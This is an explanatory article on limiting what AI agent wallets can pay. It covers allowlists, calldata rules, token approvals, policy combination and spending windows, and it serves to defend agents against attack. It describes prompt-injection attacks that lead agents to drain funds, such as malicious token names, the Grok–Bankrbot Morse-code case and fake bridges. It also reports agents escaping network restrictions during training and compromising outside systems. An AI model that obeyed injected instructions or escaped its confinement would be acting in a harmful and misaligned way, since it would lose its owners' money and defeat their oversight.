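# Limits on what autonomous agents can pay and call, and how permitted transactions can still drain funds

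## Agent wallets and why their limits are enforced outside the agent

An agent wallet is an account from which an AI agent can spend money without a person approving each payment. An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out. Many agent wallets hold their money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement. Whoever has an account's signing key, a secret number used to produce valid signatures, controls the account. The network executes any well-formed instruction that carries a valid signature, regardless of who signed it or why.

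Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls a signing key a bearer asset, meaning that whoever holds it controls everything in the wallet. By contrast, the credential for an ordinary web service usually covers a limited set of actions, and the provider can cancel it. Blockchain transfers are also final, so no bank can reverse a mistaken one. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) concludes that possession of the key is a poor basis for giving money to an agent, which needs delegated authority with limits instead.

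Most of this money is held as tokens. Tokens are recorded by a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that runs the same way for everyone who calls it. The contract keeps a table of addresses and balances, and a payment lowers one balance and raises another. A dollar stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep its price at one dollar.

Suppose a company's agent holds $100,000 in a dollar stablecoin. The agent pays three suppliers and trades on one exchange, which is a smart contract. Nobody at the company looks at individual payments.

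### From a proposal to a settled payment

Suppose one of the suppliers emails an invoice for $1,200. The agent reads the email, looks up the supplier's address and proposes a transaction. The transaction's destination is the token contract, which holds the balances, rather than the supplier. Its calldata specifies which contract function to run and with what arguments. Here it contains a short code for "transfer" (the function selector), followed by the supplier's address and the amount. A check that looked only at the destination could not distinguish paying a supplier from paying a thief, because the destination address would be the same.

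The proposal then goes to a policy engine, a component outside the agent that checks each proposed transaction against fixed rules. If the transaction passes, a signing component signs it and broadcasts it to the network. The transaction is briefly pending and public, and other people can try to get their own transactions in ahead of it. Then the network includes it in a block, the token contract moves the 1,200 tokens, and the payment has settled. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, divides this path into discovery (finding what to pay and to whom), authorization, execution and accounting. Spending limits are part of authorization.

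To trade, the agent must also grant a token approval, which lets another address, the spender, take up to a stated amount of its stablecoins later. The exchange cannot collect the agent's stablecoins without one. Approvals are easy to underrate because granting one moves no money. If the agent grants an unlimited approval to the wrong spender, its balance stays at $100,000 at first, but the spender can take the money at any time, including money deposited later.

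### What an attacker can make the agent propose

Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and token names. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this text so that the agent follows them. Cobo, a company that sells agent wallets, gives the example of a token whose name is a command to send all funds to a certain address. When the agent asks the token contract for the name in order to display it, the command enters the model's input alongside the owner's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a language model processes trusted and untrusted text as a single stream, with nothing at the source to separate instructions from data.

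*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeding, depending on the model. In nearly all scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of the attack. Contestants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

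Newer models resist prompt injection better, and on some tests much better. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in a web browser across 129 scenarios and found no successful attack, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a broader benchmark, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to July figures in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

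It is less clear whether this resistance carries over to other tasks. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports that none of 140 multi-step attacks on two slightly older models succeeded in browser tasks, but instructions planted in coding tasks worked on the same models up to 100% of the time. Saban attributes this difference to developers hardening models where attackers have been most active. If that is right, a good score in browser tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave with a wallet.

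The most direct evidence on wallets comes from a small test in *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026), which gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model a simulated wallet and ten tasks each, six of them with injected text. Both models ignored a forged invoice, and Opus 5.5 also declined a fake giveaway and a request to hand over ownership of a vault. But both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a bridge is a contract that moves tokens from one blockchain to another) because the documentation they were reading pointed to it. The proposed deposit looked no different from one into a real bridge.

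An owner needs to know both how often attacks succeed and what happens when one does, and lowering the success rate doesn't answer the second question. A pessimistic threat model is therefore useful, and Ghosh adopts one in which the attacker can make the agent propose any transactions and can act on the blockchain between the check and the execution. The attacker cannot sign with the key, alter the policy engine or rewrite the rules. The question is then what the wallet will still execute.

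The loss bound is the most money an agent can lose over a stated time. For the company's agent without limits, it is the whole $100,000, which a single transaction could take. In Ghosh's simulations, 140 separate attacks on a wallet of about $1.85 million took a total of $12.18 million when nothing checked the transactions.

A limit that assumes the worst about the agent holds for any transaction it proposes, whatever the cause, so it also covers mistakes, such as when the agent recalls the wrong address.

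### A rule in the prompt and a rule on the transaction

The simplest limit is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as one telling it to pay only three named suppliers and never more than $5,000 at a time. But the model has to apply this rule itself, so an attacker who manipulates the model can also get it to ignore the rule. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such rules "Pretty Please" policies and recommends them as guidance but not as enforcement.

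Limits that rely on the model's compliance also fail without an attacker. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service benchmarks whose tools execute any well-formed request, even one that the written policy forbids, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every action. A blockchain likewise executes any well-formed transaction, even one that the agent's policy forbids. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested an agent on an airline benchmark with the policy in its prompt. The agent ran on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Of its calls that changed a booking or other record, 66.3% broke the policy. The share fell to 2.6% when a program outside the agent checked each call against rules compiled from the same policy.

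Yu and colleagues then tested the same model under attack, using the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark. They ran 288 combinations of a user's task and an injected goal under each defence, and 48 runs with no attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text with delimiters | 36.5% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 83.3% |
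| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Gate outside the agent | 0.0% | 70.8% |

With the gate in place, the agent still issued the attacker's call in 122 of the 288 runs, not far below the 142 with no defence, but the gate refused it every time. The gate's main rule was that money could go only to someone the user had named or someone already in the transaction history. The gate also blocked some legitimate work, such as paying a bill whose payee appeared only in the bill itself, though there were too few attack-free runs to be certain how much.

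Cobo's policy engine checks a transaction's contract address, function selector and parameters, but never the agent's reasoning or the web page that prompted it. A persuasive email therefore can't get an unapproved address past the engine. A second language model acting as a reviewer can't offer the same guarantee. Ghosh had Opus 5.5 judge decoded transactions in 60 attack scenarios, and it stopped 58.3% of the attacks. It did flag some risky trades that no fixed rule would have, so a reviewer may be worth adding alongside fixed rules.

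The same narrowness means the outside rule cannot detect a fake invoice. The 0.0% in the table counts only attacks that reached the attacker's goal. In 8 other runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone already in the transaction history, which the rule allows. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and the payments totaled $41,250. The agent sent $40,000 of that in four equal payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

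The opposite objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way around whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a serious objection and discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their network restrictions during internal training and evaluation. The restrictions covered direct connections, but the agents got out indirectly through a shared service for downloading software packages. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper attributes this to a failure of complete mediation, the old security principle that every request must be checked.

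I think that diagnosis is also correct for wallets, but it makes the requirements stricter. An agent that can access the signing key has no limits, whatever rules the policy engine contains. Ghosh points to a less obvious gap, the permit, which is a signed message that grants a token approval without the wallet sending a transaction. A guard that inspects only transactions therefore can't detect it.

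### Three places to enforce a limit

A signing service is a server, run by the owner or a provider, that holds the key and signs only transactions that meet the rules. It receives the full proposed transaction and can check it against any other data its operator connects, such as market prices, invoices or the agent's payment history across several blockchains. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* would leave questions that require interpretation to this kind of off-chain control, for example whether a permitted counterparty is also appropriate. The owner has to trust the operator, the software and the custody of the key. The blockchain does not enforce the rules, so anyone who obtains the key can bypass all of them.

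A signing service also decides before the transaction executes, and conditions can change in between. Fifty of Ghosh's scenarios exploit this gap, for instance by raising a token's transfer fee after the check. A guard that simulated each transaction and then signed it missed all fifty.

With a smart-contract wallet, a contract holds the money, and the agent's key can only send it requests. The contract's code contains the rules, so a forbidden transaction fails on the blockchain. Zhang and colleagues describe the Ethereum standard ERC-4337, under which the wallet's code checks the signature and the policy before a request goes through. The wallet can read the calldata, its own balances and whatever other contracts on the same blockchain make public. It can't read an invoice, and it has access to market prices only if an outside service, called an oracle, publishes them on that blockchain.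 Its advantage is that it can compare balances before and after a transaction and cancel the entire transaction if the result is wrong.

Ghosh's full system combines a signing service with a wallet contract of this sort, and in the same fifty scenarios the attacker gained nothing. Ghosh designed both the scenarios and the defence, so this is evidence that the mechanism works, not a forecast of how it would perform in use. The extra checks raised the median computing cost of a transaction by 46%, or between $0.10 and $3.08 at the fee levels Ghosh considered. An owner who uses such a contract has to trust its code, anyone who can change that code, and the oracle if there is one.

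The token contract's allowance is the simplest of the three. The company keeps the $100,000 in an account the agent cannot sign for, and grants the agent's address a token approval of, say, $5,000. The token contract tracks the owner, the spender and the remaining amount, but does not restrict where the money goes, so a misled agent can send all $5,000 to a stranger in its first transaction. It cannot send more than $5,000 of that token until the company renews the approval. To rely on this limit, the company needs to trust only the token contract, its issuer and its own ability to keep its key safe.

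### Rules with and without memory

Some rules check each transaction by itself, such as a per-transaction cap or an allowlist, which names the only addresses, contracts or functions the agent may use. Other rules, such as a daily spending limit, depend on what the agent did earlier. These need a running total, kept in the signing service's database or the wallet contract's storage. Zhang and colleagues class token allowances with the limits on single transactions. That seems slightly off, since the remaining allowance normally shrinks with each withdrawal and so acts as a simple record of past spending.

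If the only limit on the company's agent is a cap of $5,000 per transaction, a patient attacker can empty the account with twenty payments of $5,000, each within the cap. This is the simplest form of gradual drain, in which losses build up through transactions that the rules individually permit.

Commercial agent wallets offer both kinds of rule. Reppel and Nickerson (2026) announced Coinbase's version in February in *Introducing Agentic Wallets*. It caps spending per transaction and per session, and it keeps the keys in Coinbase's infrastructure, out of the model's reach. Exodus, a wallet company, lets users set daily limits, per-transaction caps, permitted merchants and rate limits for each agent, according to The Paypers' *Exodus launches XO Cash stablecoin for AI agents*. Users can change these settings at any time.

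## Lists of approved addresses, contracts and functions

Unlike a cap, which limits how much money an agent can send, an allowlist limits where the money can go. Writing the list is harder than it may seem, even for the company in the running example, whose agent pays only three suppliers and trades on one exchange.

### Lists of recipients

The destination of a stablecoin payment is the token contract, not the supplier, as with the $1,200 invoice. The address criterion in Coinbase's *Policy Engine* compares only the destination field with a list. If the company listed its three suppliers there, the engine would reject every stablecoin payment to them. Adding the token contract would allow the payments, but it would also let the agent pay anyone.

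A working rule must therefore check that the destination is the token contract and that the decoded calldata is a call to "transfer" with an approved recipient. Privy, a company that supplies wallets to app developers, publishes an example with this structure. It requires the destination to be the contract for USDC, a widely used dollar stablecoin, and limits the amount in the decoded call. To decode a call, the engine needs the contract's ABI, a description of its functions and their arguments.

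Units are easy to get wrong in these limits. A sample rule for Coinbase's engine on the software documentation site docs.rs allows transfers of at most 10,000 to one address. Token contracts count in their smallest unit, and USDC has six decimal places, so for USDC that limit would be one cent. An owner who entered an amount in smallest units where whole USDC were required would set a cap a million times too high.

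A check on recipients can stop losses like two that have already occurred. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how an attacker had Grok, xAI's chatbot, decode a Morse-code message that contained a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a wallet, and Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $150,000. In the other case, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. The agent's operator reported the transfer as an error and put the tokens' value at about $450,000.

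A recipient list would have blocked both payments, whatever had led the agents to make them. It would also have blocked a gift of $320 from Lobstar Wilde, so an operator who wants an agent to be able to give money to strangers needs a cap instead.

Recipient lists also protect against look-alike addresses. An Ethereum address has 40 characters after its prefix, and wallet apps often show only the first and last few. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains how attackers exploit this in a scheme called address poisoning. They generate an address that matches a familiar one at both ends, then send the victim a tiny or zero-value transaction from it. The look-alike then appears in the victim's transaction history, where the victim may copy it for the next payment.

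A program that compares all 40 characters will reject the look-alike. It will also reject an address that the model has made up. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, which describes a software kit for agent wallets, gives made-up addresses as a reason to offer an allowlist mode. But the owner has to compile the list from a trustworthy source. The gate that Yu and colleagues tested on banking tasks accepted any recipient already in the transaction history. That rule would be dangerous on a blockchain, because a stranger can add an address to the history for almost nothing.

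Even with a correct list, the agent can send the wrong amount to the right supplier. It could pay $100,000 on a $1,200 invoice, or pay the same invoice eighty times. The company would know who had the money, and an honest supplier would return it, but a supplier behind the attack or a thief who had stolen the supplier's key would not. Ghosh therefore gives each approved payee its own cap, so that the agent cannot send the smallest supplier a sum that only the largest would be owed.

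### Contracts, functions and arguments

A list of approved recipients does not cover a swap on an exchange, which is more complicated than a transfer. The *Caveats reference* from MetaMask, a wallet company, documents restrictions that an account's owner can build up step by step. The owner signs a delegation, which allows another key, such as an agent's, to act for the account, and attaches conditions called caveats. When the agent uses the delegation, a contract called a caveat enforcer checks each caveat, and the call fails if a condition does not hold.

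The first caveat, `allowedTargets`, lists the contracts the agent may call. Suppose the company lists only the exchange. Most exchanges let the caller choose who receives the proceeds, so the agent could still spend the company's stablecoins on ether and have the exchange deliver the ether to a stranger, all in a single call.

`allowedMethods` narrows this to particular functions, which the owner identifies by their selectors. It matters most on a token contract, where "transfer" pays someone and "approve" grants a token approval. An agent that only pays suppliers needs only "transfer". Because the two caveats are separate lists, the agent can call any listed function on any listed contract. If it should only approve one token and only transfer another, a single delegation listing both tokens and both functions would let it approve and transfer both. Using a separate delegation for each token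 avoids this.

`allowedCalldata` checks a call's arguments by requiring certain bytes at a certain position in the calldata. The function selector takes the first 4 bytes and each simple argument takes 32, so in a transfer the recipient starts at byte 4 and the amount at byte 36. A caveat with position 4 and a supplier's address, padded to 32 bytes, permits payments only to that supplier.

This caveat tests only for an exact match, so three suppliers need three delegations. MetaMask recommends it only for arguments of fixed length. Text and lists vary in length, and MetaMask calls checking them piece by piece tedious and error-prone. Turnkey runs a signing service, and its collection of example policies, *Ethereum (EVM)*, advises owners to refer to arguments by name where they can, because a rule that uses byte positions can silently break if the contract's encoding changes.

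Zodiac Roles, a set of contracts that restrict who can do what with a shared wallet, allows more expressive rules. Each rule is a tree, as Gnosis Guild's *Conditions* explains. The contract starts at the root and decodes the calldata as it works down. Each node either tests a value (equal to, greater than, less than) or combines the nodes below it with "and" or "or". A single rule can therefore accept any of the three suppliers.

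Gnosis Guild's worked example allows swaps on the Balancer exchange only between DAI, a dollar stablecoin, and WETH, a token that represents ether. It also fixes the trading pool and requires the wallet to be both sender and recipient. The example is meant to illustrate the syntax and does not restrict the price, so an owner who copied it unchanged would have a wallet that allows swaps at any price.

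### A rule for one swap

Suppose the company wants its agent to buy ether in lots of 2,500 stablecoins, at a time when one WETH costs $2,500. The exchange is Uniswap, whose swap function `exactInputSingle` takes eight arguments, according to Uniswap's *Single Swaps*. The rule first requires that the destination is Uniswap's contract and that the function is `exactInputSingle`. It then sets conditions on the arguments:

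| Argument | Starts at byte | Condition | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sold | 4 | Equals the stablecoin | The agent sells some other asset |
| Token bought | 36 | Equals WETH | The agent buys a worthless token |
| Fee tier | 68 | Equals 0.3% | The agent trades in a pool with little money in it |
| Recipient | 100 | Equals the company's wallet | A stranger receives the ether |
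| Deadline | 132 | Any value | |
| Amount sold | 164 | Equals 2,500 | The agent makes a much larger trade |
| Minimum output | 196 | At least 0.99 WETH | The trade executes at a terrible price |
| Price limit | 228 | Equals zero, which turns it off | The exchange sells only part of the amount |

At the reference price of $2,500, the 0.99 WETH is worth $2,475, so slippage, the value lost when a trade executes at a worse price, can cost the company at most $25 per swap. Uniswap's sample code sets the minimum output to zero for simplicity, but Uniswap warns in its guide that this is a significant risk in production. Someone who sees the pending swap could trade ahead of it to worsen the price, and the swap would still go through with a minimum of zero.

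MetaMask's caveats can express most of the table directly. The first four arguments are adjacent, so one `allowedCalldata` condition covering 128 bytes fixes all their values. An exact match can't express "at least 0.99", but another caveat, `erc20BalanceChange`, can require the wallet's WETH balance to rise by at least that much. This is also a better test because it measures the amount received rather than the amount specified in the calldata.

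Some engines cannot express a rule about who receives the ether. As documented, Coinbase's criterion for arguments could not check the recipient, because it supports only simple types such as addresses, numbers and text, and Uniswap packs the eight arguments into one compound structure.

A fixed minimum also goes out of date. If ether fell to $2,000, a fair trade would return 1.25 WETH, and the rule would still accept 0.99, a loss of $520. If ether rose to $3,000, a fair trade would return about 0.83 WETH and every swap would fail. Gnosis Guild's `WithinRatio` operator deals with this by comparing two values from the calldata, here the amount sold and the minimum output, after a price adapter converts them to a common unit. The owner then has to trust the source of the price.

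### Token approvals

The main gap in contract lists is that a trading agent must be able to call "approve" on the token contract, because an exchange needs an approval before it can collect the agent's stablecoins.

Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers agent wallets with two kinds of list, and its documentation describes the problem. The contract list restricts which contracts the agent can call, but not which spender it can name in an approval. If the owner leaves the USDC contract off the list, the agent cannot grant approvals, so swaps that need a new one fail. If the owner includes it, the agent can approve any spender. Circle's setup instructions for swaps call for listing both the token to be sold and Circle's own swap contract, so a trading agent with only a contract list is open to this attack.

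Adding a recipient list closes most of the gap. Circle applies the list to recipients of transfers and to spenders in approvals of USDC and EURC, its euro stablecoin. If the company listed its three suppliers and the exchange, an approval of either stablecoin for any other address would fail. But the documented protection for spenders covers only those two stablecoins. To sell its WETH later, the agent would have to approve the exchange to take it, and the list would not check the spender in that approval.

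The combined list also lets the agent approve a supplier as a spender, which it never needs to do. Circle counts each approval at its full amount towards the spending cap, which limits the damage. An engine that can decode arguments can allow transfers only to suppliers and approvals only for the exchange. For example, *Self Audit*, a review of the permissions that let the firm karpatkey manage the endowment of the naming service ENS, lists each allowed approval as a pair of a token and a spender, such as DAI and one particular contract of the exchange SushiSwap.

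No list can undo a token approval that already exists. Circle warns that its policies check only requests sent through Circle, and that a spender can use an existing approval without passing those checks. The spender collects the money by sending its own transaction to the token contract, which looks up the approval and moves the tokens. The wallet takes no part in this, so a smart-contract wallet's rules don't run either.

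Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a payment protocol for agents in which the owner can freeze an agent at any time, but notes that a freeze also leaves in place any approvals already granted. A company that adds limits to a wallet already in use should therefore revoke the old approvals first or move the money to a new wallet.

An approval is safest when it ends with the trade. Ghosh's policy covers batches, whose calls either all execute or all fail, and requires that no untrusted spender still has an approval when the batch ends. If the company applied this rule to its exchange, the agent could approve and swap 2,500 stablecoins in one batch, but a batch that approved 100,000 and swapped 2,500 would fail because 97,500 would still be approved. For approvals that remain after a trade, MetaMask has a caveat that lets an agent revoke approvals and do nothing else. An attacker who took over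 such an agent could interrupt the company's trading but not take its money.

### Signed messages

Rules on transactions don't cover approvals that an agent grants by signing a message, such as the permits Ghosh points out. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) proposes checking every request to sign during an agent's session, whether for a transaction, a structured message or an EIP-7702 authorization, which makes an ordinary account run a contract's code. The checker relies on a registry of the contracts that act on structured messages, with a rule for each. According to the paper, the registry should be manageable because it involves only a few audited contracts per blockchain, and they seldom change.

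Turnkey's engine can already read the fields of these messages, but two of its example rules are too loose. One allows permits for USDC without checking the spender or the amount. The other is labelled as allowing permissions below 100 USDC, but it applies to messages that can authorize several token transfers at once. It accepts a message if any one of the amounts is below 100 USDC, however large the others are. Turnkey's language has an operator that would fix this by requiring every transfer to meet the condition.

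Turnkey warns that a rule that denies requests based on a particular field has no effect on kinds of signing request that lack that field. A rule that blocks a contract by checking the transaction's destination address therefore doesn't block signed messages that involve the contract.

A request to sign a bare hash contains nothing to check, because a hash is a short fingerprint of a message and nobody can reconstruct the message from it. Coinbase's operation for signing a hash therefore takes no criteria, and the owner can only allow it or reject it outright. An owner who allows it gives up every other limit, because the hash could be that of any transaction. Wang's design never signs a bare hash, and when it cannot decode a request, it refers the request to a person.

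### How rules combine

Even when each rule is sound, the way an engine combines them can weaken one of them. Coinbase documents a policy in which the first rule accepts any transaction of up to 1 ether (ETH) and the second accepts up to 2 ETH if the destination is on a list. The engine checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches, so the list affects only transactions between 1 and 2 ETH, and the engine accepts a payment of 0.5 ETH to an unlisted address.

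This policy's limits apply to the transaction's value field, which counts only ether. A stablecoin transfer from the company's wallet would normally have a value of zero in that field, so the first rule would accept a transfer of the entire $100,000 to anyone. Coinbase offers a separate criterion that measures the dollar value of the tokens a transaction moves or exposes. To enforce the list, the owner can put the limit and the list into a single rule, since the engine requires all of a rule's criteria to hold.

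The order of policies also matters. Coinbase allows one policy for a whole project and another for an individual account. The engine evaluates the project policy first and checks the account policy only if no project rule matches. One of Coinbase's code samples limits an account to 1 ETH per transaction and the project to 5 ETH, both for the same address. Under the documented order, a 3 ETH transaction from that account would go through even though the account's policy forbids it.

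In Wang's protocol, an agent can have several policies, each with its own amounts and lists, and a request succeeds if any one of them permits it. Wang intends each policy to grant permission for one purpose, such as paying a particular vendor up to $100, and the agent to have all of these permissions. Wang accepts that the most permissive matching policy therefore decides, and makes the owner responsible for not issuing broad ones. An owner could issue a broad policy by accident, because an empty address list allows every address.

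Privy's *Overview* describes an engine in which any rule that denies a request overrides all rules that allow it. Prohibitions are therefore reliable, but only where the owner has written them. Coinbase's two rules would accept the same 0.5 ETH in Privy's engine, since neither denies anything. MetaMask's *delegation scopes* describes delegations that start with a defined scope, which each caveat can only narrow. Adding a caveat therefore cannot expand what the agent may do, but issuing a second delegation can.

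Any of these engines can end up allowing more than the owner intended. Testing a payment that should succeed won't reveal this, so the owner has to try transactions that should fail, such as sending one dollar to an unlisted address or approving an unlisted spender.

### Approved contracts whose code can change

A contract list contains addresses, but the code that runs when an address is called can change. Ethereum has no built-in way to upgrade a contract, so developers use a proxy. *Specification is Law* (2022) explains that the proxy keeps the address and the stored data, and passes each call to a second contract, the implementation, whose code runs on the proxy's data. The proxy also stores the implementation's address. Anyone who can change this stored address can replace the contract's behaviour, while the address on the company's list stays the same.

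Overall, few contracts appear to have their code replaced. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) classified 3% of 44 million contracts as upgradeable proxies. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (2024) examined 32,186 proxies on Ethereum and found that 583, or 1.81%, had changed their implementation. Those 583 had used three implementations on average and 25 at most. But these figures count an abandoned experiment the same as a major exchange, so they are weak evidence about the contracts that agents use.

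The risk of approving an upgradeable contract depends largely on who can upgrade it. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) calls it bad governance when a single ordinary account controls upgrades for an application with thousands of users. Anyone who stole that account's key could rewrite a contract that all of those users had approved. *Specification is Law* would let only a designated "trusted deployer" upgrade contracts, so users' safety would depend on how far they can trust that deployer.

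If a thief replaced the exchange's code, checks on the arguments would no longer protect the wallet, because the new code could keep the stablecoins even if the calldata satisfied every row of the table. The swap would still fail, since the wallet's WETH balance must rise by at least 0.99. But the new code could use any approval left over from earlier trades to take tokens without the agent doing anything. The risk of replaced code is therefore another reason to check balances and to leave no approvals behind.

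A signing service can also look up the implementation's address before it signs and refuse if the address differs from the one the owner reviewed. EIP-1967, the most common proxy standard, stores this address in a known place. As with other checks that run before execution, the code could change between the check and the execution. The check would also stop the agent after every legitimate upgrade until someone reviewed the new code.

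### Paying sellers the agent has never met

A list of approved addresses suits a company with three suppliers much better than an agent that buys data or computing from whichever seller is cheapest that day, because the agent's owner cannot name the sellers in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe the trade-off, in which loose policies allow large unauthorized payments and tight ones stop agents from doing legitimate work. Some sellers also don't have a fixed address. Wang's protocol uses a new address for each transaction to protect privacy, and Fireblocks, a company that sells custody services, treats one-time addresses as a separate kind of destination in its rules.

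An alternative is to list the addresses an agent must not pay. Privy describes this for x402, a protocol programs use to pay for individual web requests. Privy's engine reads the recipient from the signing request and does not sign if the address is on a sanctions list. The check serves the list's legal purpose but offers little protection against theft, since a thief can create a new address for free.

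Another option is to ask a person whenever the recipient is new, which LambdaClass supports as a setting. Wang's protocol has an optional review that covers only the first payment under a policy. After one successful payment, the agent can pay new recipients without review unless an address list prevents it. Wang also warns that an attacker who triggers a flood of requests, for example 50 in half an hour, may wear the owner down into approving them without looking.

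*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* has the wallet make what is in effect a small list for each purchase. When the owner approves a purchase, the wallet looks up the merchant's payout addresses in a registry it trusts and stores them with the token, the amount and the expiry date. It then checks every signing request from the agent against that record. This lets the agent buy from merchants it has never dealt with, as long as a person approves the terms and the registry has the right addresses.

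The remaining option for an agent that makes thousands of tiny purchases without approval is to let it pay anyone, but only small amounts. Coinbase's two-rule example is sensible if the owner sets the limits in dollars and makes the first one, for payments to strangers, low enough. If that limit is $1, a misled agent loses at most $1 per payment to a stranger. However, neither rule limits the number of payments, so 100,000 of them would still empty the company's account.

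## Spending limits and the most an agent can lose under them

An allowlist does not limit how much an agent sends to the addresses on it, so owners usually add spending limits. Suppose the company sets a cap of $500 per transaction and a limit of $2,000 a day. How much it can lose depends on how the software defines a day. The calculations below assume that the agent does whatever an attacker wants, that every dollar it sends is lost, and that the software counts every payment, which real counters sometimes fail to do.

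### Caps on single transactions

A cap of $500 per transaction limits the loss from n payments to n × $500, but, as with the $5,000 cap earlier, nothing limits n. The agent would need 200 payments to empty the wallet, and it could make them as fast as the network accepted them.

The cap still protects against a single large mistake, such as Lobstar Wilde's transfer of all its tokens to a stranger.

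Limiting the number of transactions as well as the size of each one caps how much an agent can spend over a given period. Gnosis Guild's *Allowances* describes a limit on how often an agent may call a function. With a limit of four calls a day at $500 each, the agent can spend at most $2,000 a day, and the contract never has to add up amounts. But a $5 payment uses up as much of the call limit as a $500 one.

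Human spenders can also get around a per-transaction cap this way. Lido is an organization whose token holders control a shared treasury. Its committees could make payments from the treasury, each below a cap, but the contracts did not limit a committee's total. *EasyTrack limits and budgets*, a Lido design record, therefore proposes a budget for each period, which only a vote of the token holders could change.

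### Fixed windows

A fixed window is a spending period that restarts at set times. Daily limits in GopherHole's service for AI agents reset at midnight UTC, according to its documentation, *Spending limits*. If the company's limit worked this way, the agent could spend $2,000 at 23:58 and another $2,000 at 00:01. The two amounts would count toward different days' limits, so eight payments totaling $4,000 would pass within three minutes.

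The general bound depends on how many windows a period can overlap. Let C be the limit, W the length of a window and T the length of the period. A period that overlaps k windows must last longer than the k − 2 windows in the middle, so (k − 2) × W < T. The largest k that satisfies this is ⌈T/W⌉ + 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The agent can therefore lose at most

C × (⌈T/W⌉ + 1).

For three minutes, T/W rounds up to 1, which gives two windows and $4,000. For ten days, the formula gives eleven windows and $22,000.

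Tempo's *TIP-1011* specifies spending limits that the Tempo blockchain itself enforces. The first window begins when the owner authorizes the agent's key, so the boundary between windows need not be at midnight. At each payment, the network checks whether the current window has ended. If it has, the network restores the full limit and moves the window's end forward by whole windows until it is in the future. The network then refuses the payment if it exceeds the remaining amount, and otherwise subtracts the payment from that amount.

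When a company changes an agent's spending limit on Tempo, the full new limit immediately becomes available to spend, even though the current window doesn't restart. If the agent had already spent $2,000 today and the company responded by lowering the limit to $1,000, the agent could spend another $1,000 today.

### Rolling windows

A rolling window covers a fixed period ending at the present moment. In Privy's *Using stateful policies*, a 24-hour window covers the last 86,400 seconds, so a wallet that uses up its limit at 11:59 PM cannot spend again until 11:59 PM the next day. A rolling limit of $2,000 prevents the burst around midnight because payments made at 11:58 PM still count at 12:01 AM.

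To find the bound, cut the period T into consecutive pieces of length W, the last of which may be incomplete. There are ⌊T/W⌋ + 1 pieces, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the agent can spend at most C in each. The bound is

C × (⌊T/W⌋ + 1).

Under a $2,000 limit over a rolling 24-hour window, an agent can spend at most $2,000 in any period shorter than 24 hours. The maximum for a period of exactly 24 hours is $4,000, but only because that period includes both end points. The agent could spend $2,000 at noon and another $2,000 at noon the next day, when the first payments have just dropped out of the window.

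A rolling window requires storing a list of recent payments and their times, while a fixed window requires only a total and a date. Storage on a blockchain is expensive, which is probably why signing services tend to offer rolling windows and smart contracts tend to use fixed ones.

Some limits described as rolling are fixed windows with a movable start. Klink, which lets agents spend USDC within limited sessions, presents its "rolling" daily cap as a defence against bursts at midnight. In its published code, however, the spending total resets to zero at the first transfer made at least 24 hours after the window began. Under a $2,000 cap, an agent that spent $1 at the start of a window could spend $1,999 just before the window ended and $2,000 just after, which is nearly twice the cap in a short time.

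Kova Wallet's *Spending limit* describes a true rolling window, which adds up the payments from the last 24 hours each time. But in its plain-language explanation, the window opens with the first transaction at 3 PM and closes at 3 PM the next day, which sounds more like Klink's window.

An owner can test whether a product's daily limit uses a true rolling window or resets by setting the limit to $10, then spending $1 in the morning and $9 in the evening. The next morning, just after the time of the $1 payment, a true rolling window will allow only about $1, while a limit that resets will allow the full $10.

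### Refill limits

A refill limit is a budget that grows at a steady rate r up to a maximum of B dollars. Each payment reduces the budget, and the system refuses any payment larger than what remains. Over a time T, the agent can spend only what the budget held at the start, at most B, plus what was added since, at most rT. The agent can therefore lose at most B + rT.

Computer networks have long limited data traffic the same way. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, proves the bound by tracking one quantity, which for money is the remaining budget plus the amount spent minus rT. A payment lowers the remaining budget and raises the amount spent equally, and the inflow raises the remaining budget as fast as rT grows, so the quantity stays equal to B as long as the budget isn't full. Once the budget is full, further inflow is lost, so an agent can't save up for a burst larger than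 B.

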